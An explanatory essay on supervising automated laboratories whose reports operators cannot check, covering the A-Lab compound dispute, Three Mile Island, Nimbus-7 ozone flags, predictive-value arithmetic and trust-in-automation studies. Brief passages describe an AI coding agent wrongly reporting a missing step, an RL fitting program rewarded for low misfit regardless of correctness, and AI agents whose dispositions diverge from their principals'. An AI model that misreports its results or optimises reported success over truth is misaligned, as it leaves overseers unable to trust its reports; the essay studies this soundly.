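# Human oversight of automated experiments when the operator cannot verify what a system is reporting

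## The operator, the apparatus and the report

People who oversee automated experiments direct the machines that run them, read what the machines report, and decide what to do based on those reports. Engineers first studied this kind of work in power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles, and it has since spread to laboratories. In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and software interprets the results, often with nobody in the room.

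Some of these laboratories run all night. When a rack jams after midnight at the A-Lab in Berkeley, a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Speaking to the magazine, Jason Kelly, who heads the automation company Ginkgo Bioworks, described the appeal for scientists: "I can wake up in the morning to data". Suppose a laboratory like this attempts 100 syntheses of new compounds overnight and reports 27 successes. The person in charge was asleep while the furnaces ran, has a day's other work to do, and is looking at compounds that nobody has made before. She needs to know how many of the 27 are real, preferably without making them all again.

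The operator is the person responsible for supervising the apparatus and acting on its reports, whether a technician, a scientist or the developer of an AI system. The apparatus is the automated system that carries out the experiment, including its sensors, its software and any AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own) that runs it. A report is any information the operator receives from the apparatus about what happened, from an indicator lamp or a number to a written paper. A readout is the part of a report that an instrument displays. To verify a report is to establish that it is true by means that do not depend on the apparatus being right. Rereading the log does not verify a report, because the apparatus produced the log. The operator could instead take a sample to a different instrument and ask a crystallographer to examine the diffraction pattern, provided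 the apparatus put the right powder in the labelled vial.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control, and later writers still use the framework of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. When a computer replaces the staff, the operator sets the initial conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information from the computer, which closes the control loop by itself, sensing, acting, sensing the effect and acting again. The term also has a looser sense, which covers a computer that processes data for display or expands commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback. Sheridan and Hennessy remark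 that the operator may be unable to tell which arrangement she has, because she always sees and acts through the computer. That point matters more here than either definition, because the computer that carries out her instructions also reports the results.

Sheridan divided the operator's work into five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Sheridan's *Automation* treats diagnosing problems as a separate function and lists "misplaced trust" among the ways automation alienates its users.

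In the overnight laboratory, the operator now does little in the middle of this cycle. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes how one current system divides authority between a person and an agent. The person approves a campaign once, fixing the objective, the method, the candidate wells (the small cavities in a plate that hold the samples), the injection volume and the budget. The agent then submits the wells, receives and analyses the results, records the metrics, remeasures failed wells and closes the campaign. It cannot exceed the budget, delete records or alter the history of its own actions, and a person can revoke its permission to act at any time. These limits on the agent's actions are sensible, but they do not establish whether its analysis of a given well is correct.

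People who supervise software agents show the same pattern. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring and put effort into controlling the agent beforehand and reviewing its output. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and added Wait and Review stages to Sheridan's scheme. A developer can often rerun code at her desk, so these habits may not carry over to experiments with a furnace. But Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a reason to expect the shift wherever agents work: continuous review of each action would cancel the autonomy the agent was deployed for. On their account, control moves to the instructions given before the run and the inspection after it. That inspection includes logs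 and justifications that the system itself produced, so an operator who watches less depends more on the system's report.

### What stands in the way of checking

Sometimes the operator has no access to the event that the system reports. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab's researchers know what went into a furnace and what came out, but not which reactions happened in between, and that they are installing a new furnace system to follow those reactions. A camera would show the sleeping student a jammed rack, but it would hardly show which crystal phase had formed in a crucible. Access can also be lost permanently. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) points out that some instruments now filter or summarise their data as they collect them, and nobody can re-examine a signal that the filter threw away.

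The volume of experiments is a separate obstacle, even when the operator can reach every sample. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on its robotic system, according to Scientific American. Looking at each one for a minute would take over 900 people working full time. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for pipetting robots, states that no human can audit every well at scale. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research generally, where automated methods often produce claims faster than anyone can examine them independently.

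An operator with access and time may still lack expertise. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* notes that scientists know the experiment and engineers know the robot, and that their knowledge often does not overlap. AutoLabs, which translates experimental goals into robot instructions, includes a human review before execution. A chemist reviewing the instructions would probably notice a wrong solvent but could easily miss a wrong plate position. A language model also checks each protocol against a checklist. This catches errors, but it falls short of verification in the sense above because the apparatus is checking itself.

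The hardest obstacle is that there may be no known right answer to check the report against. Baum and colleagues observe that Sheridan built his framework for physical systems with "clear ground truth". An autopilot either holds the set altitude or doesn't, and the operator can check with a second altimeter. Laboratories run experiments because nobody knows the result in advance, so a surprising report may be a discovery or a mistake. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking whether the workflow ran correctly. They call checking whether its result corresponds to physical reality "validation", which in the physical sciences can be done only by measurement. They think this is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery so far come from mathematics and computation, where a machine can check the result.

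Distinguishing the obstacles is useful because money removes only some of them. A better sensor gives access, more staff reduce the backlog, and a colleague from the engineering department can supply the missing expertise, but none of these provides reference data for a compound that no one has characterised. The operator with 27 successes on her list faces at least three of the four obstacles at once.

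### How a false report comes about

The simplest cause is a fault in the apparatus or in the materials it handles. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups. These are dangerous because they are silent. According to *AEGIS*, a run that fails silently produces corrupted data instead of an error message, and in an autonomous laboratory those data go into the model that picks the next experiments. The robot can also ruin a run while doing exactly what its program specifies, since a liquid handler executes any valid protocol, even one that makes no biological sense.

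Safeguards against faults tend to depend on the apparatus detecting them. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an operator directs a chemistry robot by exchanging messages with an AI agent. The software keeps a count of faults that can trigger a robot's removal from the autonomous loop. Restarting the server does not clear the count, which resets only when a person takes responsibility for the robot's deck or a run completes successfully. This is careful engineering, but the count would still miss any fault that goes undetected.

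A report can also be false when every instrument has worked, because the apparatus drew a bad inference from good data. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which an AI coding agent reported that a login step for a package installer was missing, although the source code it had already inspected showed that step before the installation command. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues find a similar problem in the A-Lab's corrected claims to have made new materials, where none of the errors required a flaw in the robotics.

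Some reporters gain by appearing to succeed. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory, where one party delegates work to another who knows more about what happened and may want something different. Baum and colleagues apply the theory's structure to AI agents, but they argue that an AI agent need not have interests of its own and may instead have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal set out. Selection alone could produce misleading reports. If software chooses tomorrow's recipes by their rate of reported success, it will move toward recipes that work and just as readily toward any that the analysis wrongly counts as successes.

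The right check for the operator to try depends on the cause of the error. Repeating the synthesis may expose an intermittent fault. Rerunning the same analysis on the same data will usually repeat a bad inference, in which case agreement between the two runs is no evidence that the inference is correct. Errors that come from reward are biased toward reporting success, so collecting more reports does not average them out.

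### One report and the reporter

Suppose the operator takes sample 14 to another instrument and an expert confirms the compound. She has verified one report but learned very little about sample 15. Suppose instead that she has verified nothing this morning, but knows that about 70% of the successes this laboratory reported over the past year held up under later examination. She has a fair idea of how many reports will not hold up, although she cannot vouch for any single entry.

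Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that an operator judges both a system's performance and "its reports on its own performance". An operator who cannot verify each report must rely on evidence about whether the system reports accurately. Calibration against a known quantity, test cases with known answers, second instruments, traceable records and sample audits all supply such evidence. But an operator who audits ten of 27 reported successes and verifies them must still assume that the other 17 resemble those ten.

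Any track record depends on the same assumption. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would raise an agent's autonomy only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates. This seems right, but evidence from last year's compounds applies to this year's only to the extent that the chemistry, instruments and software have stayed similar.

### What 27 successes are worth

The reliability of a report here means its predictive value, which is the share of reports of that kind that are true. Suppose 20 of the 100 syntheses truly succeed. The analysis software correctly labels 95% of these, or 19, as successes. It also labels 10% of the 80 failures, or 8, as successes. The operator therefore receives 27 reports of success, of which 19 are true, so the predictive value of "success" in this laboratory is 19/27, or about 70%.

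The software looks better than that by the usual measure, since it labels 91 of the 100 syntheses correctly. But eight of its nine errors are in the list of successes, which is the list the operator cares about, while 72 of its 73 reports of failure are true. Someone who hears "91% accurate" may well expect, wrongly, that nine in ten of the listed successes are real.

Three quantities determine the result. The base rate *b* is the share of attempts that truly succeed, the hit rate *h* is the share of true successes that the analysis labels as successes, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of failures that it also labels as successes. Then

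predictive value = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the numbers above, the predictive value is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or 70%. The numerator counts true reports of success and the denominator counts all reports of success. Since failures usually outnumber successes in a search for something new, even a modest false-positive rate can produce many false reports of success. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the predictive value only to 71%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 83%.

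The base rate belongs to the chemistry and not to the software, and it can spoil the list while the software stays exactly as good as before. For 10,000 attempts, with the hit rate still at 95% and the false-positive rate at 10%:

| True successes | Reported and true | Reported but false | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 800 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 51% |
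| 500 | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 100 | 95 | 990 | 9% |

Below a base rate of about 9.5%, a reported success is more likely false than true. Real research is close to that rate. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, complained to Scientific American that "we fail 90 percent of the time". One remedy he named was a more automated laboratory that fails at the same rate but runs many more experiments. With the analysis in this example, such a laboratory would report more true successes and nearly as many additional false ones.

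This reasoning assumes that the operator knows the three rates, but she has only the list. She would expect 27 reported successes in 100 attempts from the laboratory described above, but also from one where the false-positive rate was 20% and only about 9 of the 100 syntheses had worked. In the second laboratory, two thirds of her list would be false. She cannot tell from the 27 entries which laboratory she has. To learn the false-positive rate, she needs some syntheses that she already knows failed.

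## Where a report goes wrong between the event and the display

The overnight laboratory's eight false reports of success may have gone wrong at different points between the furnace and the operator's screen. The entry "sample 14: success" in the operator's morning list comes at the end of a six-step process.

| Link | What happens to sample 14 | What the link adds | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
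| Event | Powders react in a furnace and leave a product | The fact that the report is supposed to be about | The intermediate reactions, unless something records them |
| Sensor | A detector counts X-rays scattered by the product | A measurement | Every property to which the detector does not respond |
| Filtering | Software removes background and marks implausible values | A cleaner signal | Weak or unexpected features that look like noise |
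| Interpretation | Software matches the signal to a compound | A name and an amount | Other compounds that would also match |
| Summary | A rule turns the amount into "success" or "failure" | A verdict that people can count | Purity, confidence and the second-best explanation |
| Display | The verdict appears in a list | A place where the operator will look | Whatever does not fit on the screen |

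Each link works from what the previous one passes on, so a later link can rarely restore what an earlier one lost. Small losses also add up. If each of the five links after the event passes information on correctly in 95% of cases, and their errors are independent, the whole chain does so in only about 77% of cases (0.95^5), although an engineer who inspected any single link would find it working well.

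### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The best-known failure at the sensor link happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early on March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the second reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed to lower it. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the valve then failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group TMIA, the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident.

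A lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. But the lamp was connected only to the command, not to the valve's position. It indicated the command correctly throughout the accident, and a technician who tested the bulb and the wiring would have found no fault.

The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the President's Commission found that the indicator light was added to the control room after that incident. The plant's managers therefore knew that the valve could stick, but the light they added as a remedy would look the same whether it stuck or not.

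Other instruments responded to the leak, but none combined the readings to show that the valve was open. BTW Media lists four signs: the drain pipe behind the valve was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, the building's sump was filling with water, and the reactor coolant pressure was falling. An open valve explains all four because it lets hot, slightly radioactive water out of the cooling system, through the drain pipe and eventually onto the floor.

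The operators told the commission that the pipe normally ran hot because that valve or another one had been leaking slightly for some time. One of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F, but the shift supervisor attributed this to heat left over from the valve's brief opening at the start. That explanation was reasonable for a few minutes, but became less so as the pipe stayed hot, because leftover heat would have faded.

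The operators also had a reading that seemed to rule out a loss of water. The pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, showed a rising water level, and their training stressed that they must never let it fill completely, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A high level in that tank normally means that the system has plenty of water, but with steam and water mixed in the cooling system, the level could rise while the reactor lost coolant. The commission found that the operators had never had specific training on the dangers of this condition. The gauge correctly measured the level in the tank, but the operators wrongly inferred from it that the reactor had enough water.

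Operators closed a second valve further down the pipe and stopped the leak about two hours and twenty-two minutes after it began, too late to keep a minor fault from becoming the accident.

An entry in an automated laboratory's log may record a measurement or only a command. "Furnace at 900°C" may come from a thermometer in the furnace or from the temperature the program requested, and "Powder dispensed: 2.00 g" may come from a balance or from the instruction sent to the dispenser. When the equipment works properly, the two kinds of entry are identical, so the operator can tell them apart only by tracing the wiring or the code to find what physical change, if any, would alter the entry.

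### The low ozone values from Nimbus-7

A sensor may measure the right thing and still produce values that nobody believes. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported from ground measurements that the ozone layer over Antarctica had been thinning severely each spring. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. According to a story that many textbooks and talks repeat, NASA missed the ozone hole because its software discarded the low values as impossible.

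NASA scientists who worked on the data dispute this. On their account, the software kept values below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone in a column of air) but flagged them as possible errors, because earlier measurements had rarely been that low. In 1984, before the British paper appeared, members of the team noticed a cluster of flagged values over Antarctica in the October 1983 data. They first suspected their instrument and compared its values with ground readings from the South Pole, which looked normal but later turned out to be wrong. The team published its satellite maps of the hole in 1986, after the British result.

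The popular story is therefore wrong that the values were deleted, but it has a point about the delay. A flag that means "probably an error" gives people a reason to look elsewhere first, though it is hard to say how much sooner the team would have acted without it. Because the values were flagged rather than deleted, the scientists could go back and map the hole in earlier years.

Filters of this kind take their limits from past results, so the more a true result differs from anything seen before, the more likely the filter is to treat it as a fault. This makes them least reliable for the new findings a laboratory most hopes to detect. Loosening the limits lets more real faults through. A sensible compromise is to keep every raw value and show the operator how many the filter has marked and where they cluster, since random faults would seldom cluster over one continent in one month.

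### How the A-Lab identifies a powder

The dispute over the A-Lab in Berkeley concerns the interpretation link, and to follow it one needs to know how chemists identify a crystalline powder. A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. When X-rays strike it, they scatter from parallel layers of atoms, and at most angles the scattered waves cancel out. They reinforce one another only where

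*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the distance between layers, *θ* the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* a whole number. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so for each spacing some of them lie at the right angle, and the detector records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are. The result is a one-dimensional plot of a three-dimensional structure, and different structures can produce the same plot. If the powder is a mixture, the plot is the sum of its ingredients' patterns.

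Rietveld refinement, named after the crystallographer Hugo Rietveld, works backwards from such a plot. The analyst proposes the compounds that she thinks are present, each with its crystal structure. Software calculates the pattern they would produce together and adjusts the spacings, the proportions and a few other quantities until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

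*R*wp = √( Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ² )

where *y*ᵢ is the measured intensity at the *i*-th angle, *c*ᵢ the calculated intensity, and *w*ᵢ a weight that gives precise measurements more influence. A lower value means a closer fit. The procedure adjusts the compounds in the proposal. It does not consider compounds that the analyst left out.

The A-Lab automated both the proposal of compounds and the fit to the X-ray pattern. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that mix and heat the ingredients, grind the product and place it in an X-ray instrument. *Nature* later corrected the paper, and the corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), sets out the analysis in detail. A neural network first proposes which compounds are present.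 The software runs 100 variants of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off. It picks the compound that most variants predict and uses the share that predict it as its confidence. The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so the researchers trained the network on patterns simulated from computed crystal structures.

A second program then performs the Rietveld fit. Szymanski and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. They rewarded it for lowering *R*wp and penalized it for crashing the fitting software or taking many steps without improvement. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, it recovered roughly the right proportions. This is decent evidence that it could fit a mixture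 whose ingredients it had been given, but its reward did not depend on whether those ingredients were correct.

### The claim of 41 new compounds

In the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, using 355 experiments. They called the compounds novel and wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets before. Two more targets formed after researchers reground and reheated the samples by hand, which brought the total to 43.

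Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after publication, as Chemistry World (2024) recounts, and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton for a fuller analysis. The result was Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined all 43 compounds. The A-Lab's researchers had classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product by weight. Among the 36 successes, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error:

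| Error | Successes affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was so poor that it could not support the identification | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering of the atoms, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

The categories overlap, and 35 of the 36 successes had at least one of these errors.

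For example, the published fit for a target containing barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were starting materials that had not fully reacted.

The most common error involves disorder in crystals. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions. In a disordered one, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides form a mixed salt. The Materials Project, the database that supplied the A-Lab's targets, lists only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot put three quarters of one atom and one quarter of another in the same place. Many of its "theoretical" compounds are therefore ordered versions of known disordered substances. Five of the A-Lab's successes were lead-antimony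 oxides whose disordered versions appeared in the literature in the 1980s.

The second error in the table follows from the same problem. When the predicted ordered structure fitted the data badly, the A-Lab's researchers sometimes replaced it with a disordered version and counted the result as a success. They disclosed this in their methods. Leeman and colleagues object that this changes the prediction to suit the data, and that most of these disordered versions were already on record.

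They concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and that other chemists had already published all three between 2021 and 2023. On this reading, the laboratory had discovered no new material.

They acknowledge that they lacked the original measurements and had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they do not claim that their alternative fits are definitive. For some compounds they matched the main peaks to known substances without a full fit. These limitations matter more for their claims about what the powders were than for their claim that the published evidence was inadequate, because a reader can see an unexplained peak in the original plot without refitting the data.

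### Why a good fit did not identify the compound

Half of the 36 successes were not criticized for a very poor fit, but many of those are still disputed. A fit shows that a proposed structure is compatible with the pattern. To show that the structure is present, the researcher also has to show that the plausible alternatives are less compatible. If a known compound and a new one would produce the same pattern equally well, observing that pattern does not change the odds between them.

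The patterns can be nearly identical because X-rays scatter from electrons, and elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them similarly. One A-Lab target contained magnesium, titanium, nickel and oxygen, and its ordered and disordered forms produce peaks at the same angles with only slight differences in height. Leeman and colleagues think very careful measurement might tell them apart, but they found no such measurement in the paper. For another target, a vanadium oxide with magnesium and copper, the clearest sign of order would be an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees. The interpretation failed because of this choice at the sensor link, and better software could not have recovered the missing peak.

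Even when the decisive peak lies within range, a single score such as *R*wp can fail to show that it is missing. *R*wp adds up the misfit over thousands of points, so a slightly wrong peak shape, which hardly matters to a chemist, can raise it as much as a missing peak that rules out the whole identification. Less symmetrical structures also have more adjustable parameters, so they can fit a curve more closely whether or not they are correct. Rewarding a program for a low score gives it no incentive to treat these cases differently.

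The A-Lab's report that it made the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ is disputed, although the powder contained the right elements in the right proportions and a model of it fitted the measured pattern reasonably well. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion to form a disordered crystal. The crystal's repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it shrinks roughly in step with the share of nickel. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way between the two, which corresponds to three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. The predicted compound is ordered and should produce a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the powder was the familiar disordered mixture and that the predicted compound had not formed.

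Some of the eight false successes among the operator's 27 may therefore have excellent fits. If a known relative of the target formed in those crucibles, a program that fits curves more closely will report success with more confidence. She would do better with software that must also fit the known relatives and report how much worse they fit than the target.

### The correction and the remaining dispute

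*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. They also wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the corrected title no longer includes the word "novel".

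The number 36 appears by coincidence in both the critique by Leeman and colleagues and the correction. The 36 successes they criticised included two that needed human help and excluded the partial successes. The 36 in the correction are the confirmed cases among the 40 that the A-Lab reported on its own.

The re-analysis addresses the main objection to the original method. According to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain each pattern, and in all 36 cases they obtained a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. Peer reviewers assessed this work after publication. Leeman and colleagues wrote two years earlier, so they could not respond to it. But the re-analysis came from the team whose claim was in question, and it used the same X-ray patterns. It could correct a bad inference from those patterns,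 but four compounds remain undecided because the patterns lack the information needed to settle them.

The main remaining disagreement is about what counts as the target. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version with the same composition and crystal structure. They argue that the database has to represent compounds as ordered even where real samples would be disordered, so disorder alone should not make an experiment a failure. Their corrected paper still lists Mg₃NiO₄ as one of the two compounds that formed after regrinding and reheating. Leeman and colleagues reject this standard because order affects magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour, and for many of the targets it was the only feature that distinguished the prediction from a known substance.

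The first standard is reasonable for testing whether the recipe software can produce a powder of a given composition and general structure, but the second is needed to establish whether a predicted material exists. The correction withdrew the claim that the materials were new to science, which had attracted the most attention, but left in place a more modest claim about synthesis that Leeman and colleagues also doubted.

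The share of the A-Lab's reported successes that were true depends heavily on what counts as success, even though the furnaces, the powders and most of the X-ray patterns are the same under each definition. If success means that the target formed in an ordered or partly disordered version, at least 36 of 40 reports (90%) were true. If it means that the predicted ordered compound formed, Leeman and colleagues would accept three of 43 (7%). If it means that the material was new to science, they would accept none.

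The two sides agree more about what to do next. Leeman and colleagues want measurements of each product's elemental composition as well as its diffraction pattern. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had already acknowledged in December 2023 that a person could do a better refinement, but he insisted that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

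### Losses in the summary and on the display

Much of the trouble over the A-Lab arose after the analysis, when its results were reduced to a count. The laboratory stopped working on a target once that compound made up more than half of the product. That is a practical rule for deciding whether to try another recipe, but Leeman and colleagues point out that chemists who report a new compound usually aim for a nearly pure sample. The headline figure of 41 did not indicate purity. The corrected paper states that many of the samples contain prominent by-products and that only 30% of the 353 recipes tested produced their targets, but a reader who saw only "36 of 57" would not learn this.

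A summary can easily keep some of this information. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab's group has since published an analysis method that flags ambiguous results for a human expert. Sample 14 could then appear in the morning list as "success", "failure" or "ambiguous", perhaps with the name of the compound that came second. The operator would have a shorter list of successes and a better idea of where to spend her first hour.

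Even when a warning is correct, the operator has to notice it. According to TMIA, fourteen seconds into the accident at Three Mile Island, an operator noticed that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. He did not notice two lamps that correctly showed that a valve was closed on each of the feedwater lines, so no water could reach the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

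## How operators come to trust or distrust a readout

An operator who notices a readout still has to decide whether to believe it. At Three Mile Island, the operators trusted an indicator lamp and explained away a high pipe temperature, although the temperature was better evidence. People usually go by how much they trust the instrument rather than calculate the odds, and that trust grows or shrinks with experience.

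Trust means the operator's belief that the apparatus will perform as needed, and reliance means acting on its reports without checking them. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which most later researchers build on, distinguishes the two because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may distrust a report and still act on it because she has no time to check. Trust is well matched when it rises and falls with what the apparatus can do, but it can also be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

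An operator can keep her trust in line with a system's reliability by counting how often its reports prove true. Suppose the operator of the overnight laboratory has had 40 of its reported successes checked elsewhere, and 28 were true. She would then estimate a 70% chance that the next one is true. If that one is false, her estimate falls to 28/41, or 68%. A single bad result should change her estimate very little unless it suggests that something has changed, such as a worn part or a new version of the software. In that case, she should give the older results less weight. In the best-known experiments on trust, operators' trust fell much further than this after one bad trial, then mostly recovered.

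### The simulated pasteurisation plant

Neville Moray ran those experiments with Bonnie Muir and later with John Lee, using a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee reprogrammed Muir's plant to repeat her study. In this version, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A valve then sends milk between 70 and 85°C to the output vat, discards hotter milk as burnt, and returns cooler milk to the first vat. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. She sets the flow and temperature of the steam that heats the milk. She can also type in a target rate for the pump or switch it to automatic, which matches its rate to the incoming milk.

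Lee and Moray had operators run a plant with a deliberately unreliable pump and rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes the plant as making orange juice. During a fault, the pump delivered a different amount from the one requested. The average error was 15, 20, 30 or 35%, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted the results for fighter cockpits. Moray told Raeth and Reising that the flow varied at random around the requested value, with a constant error added, so the operators never saw one fixed discrepancy.

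Muir and Moray found that operators used the automatic pump more, and watched it less, when they trusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if the plant's output did not suffer. But their distrust of a faulty component did not spread to similar controllers that worked independently. That is sensible when the other parts don't depend on the faulty one. A jammed rack in the overnight laboratory is no reason to doubt the X-ray detector, but it is a reason to doubt whatever depends on the rack, including which powder ended up in which vial.

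### The equation for trust

Lee and Moray used time-series analysis, which relates each value in a sequence to earlier ones, to describe how trust changed from trial to trial. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give, and a term for random variation, the equation is

*T*ₜ = 0.570 *T*ₜ₋₁ − 0.740 *F*ₜ + 0.296 *F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062 *P*ₜ − 0.013 *P*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ

Here *T* is trust on the ten-point scale, and *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error. *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *a* is the random variation. The subscript *t* marks the current trial and *t*−1 the one before.

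The first term carries 57% of the previous trial's trust into the present, so only about 6% of a rating's influence remains after five trials. The second term lowers trust by 0.74 points for each step in the size of the fault. The third restores part of that loss on the next trial, because a past fault reduced operators' trust in the pump less than the 57% carry-over alone would imply. The fourth raises trust by 0.062 points for each percentage point of performance, and the fifth removes a little of that gain one trial later. Moray told Raeth and Reising that including earlier trials did not improve the fit.

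Suppose the pump has a 35% error for a single trial and performance drops by 20 percentage points in that trial. Compared with a run without a fault, the equation gives these falls in trust, in points on the ten-point scale:

| Trials since the fault | Caused by the fault itself | Caused by the lower performance | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96 | 1.24 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
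| 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Most of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the rest takes several more. Poor performance lowers trust for longer than the fault does. One trial later, 36% of the effect of poor performance remains, compared with 17% of the fault's.

In the equation, trust always returns to its starting level after the automation's reliability improves, but Lee and See report that real operators' trust did not fully recover. They suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the repaired controller at work. When a fault continued, trust fell until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it, and then rose again. The equation has no term for understanding, so while a fault continues, trust can recover only through better performance. If the largest fault persists and performance holds steady,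 trust in the equation stays about four points lower.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model lacks an explanation for why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that it may apply only to the experiment that produced it, because it needs measurements of faults and performance. The overnight laboratory's operator has neither measurement, only a list of reported successes. If she treats the length of the list as performance, her trust will move in the wrong direction. If the false-positive rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the laboratory would report 35 successes instead of 27, but the share of true ones would fall from 70% to 54%.

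### Confidence in one's own skill

Whether operators use automation depends partly on how confident they are in their own manual control. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had operators rate both this confidence and their trust in a plant's three automatic controllers. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to leave the automation on.

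People's self-confidence does not always match their skill. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people trusted themselves more than an automatic system, although the system was modelled on their own behaviour and performed equally well. In another experiment, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and their use of it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

Once the furnace has cooled, the laboratory's operator can no longer intervene in the synthesis, but she can still overrule the software's analysis of the result. A chemist who is confident in her reading of diffraction patterns may reject real successes, while one who is unsure may accept false ones. Neither knows how often her own readings are right, because the compounds are new.

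### What remains when the results are out of sight

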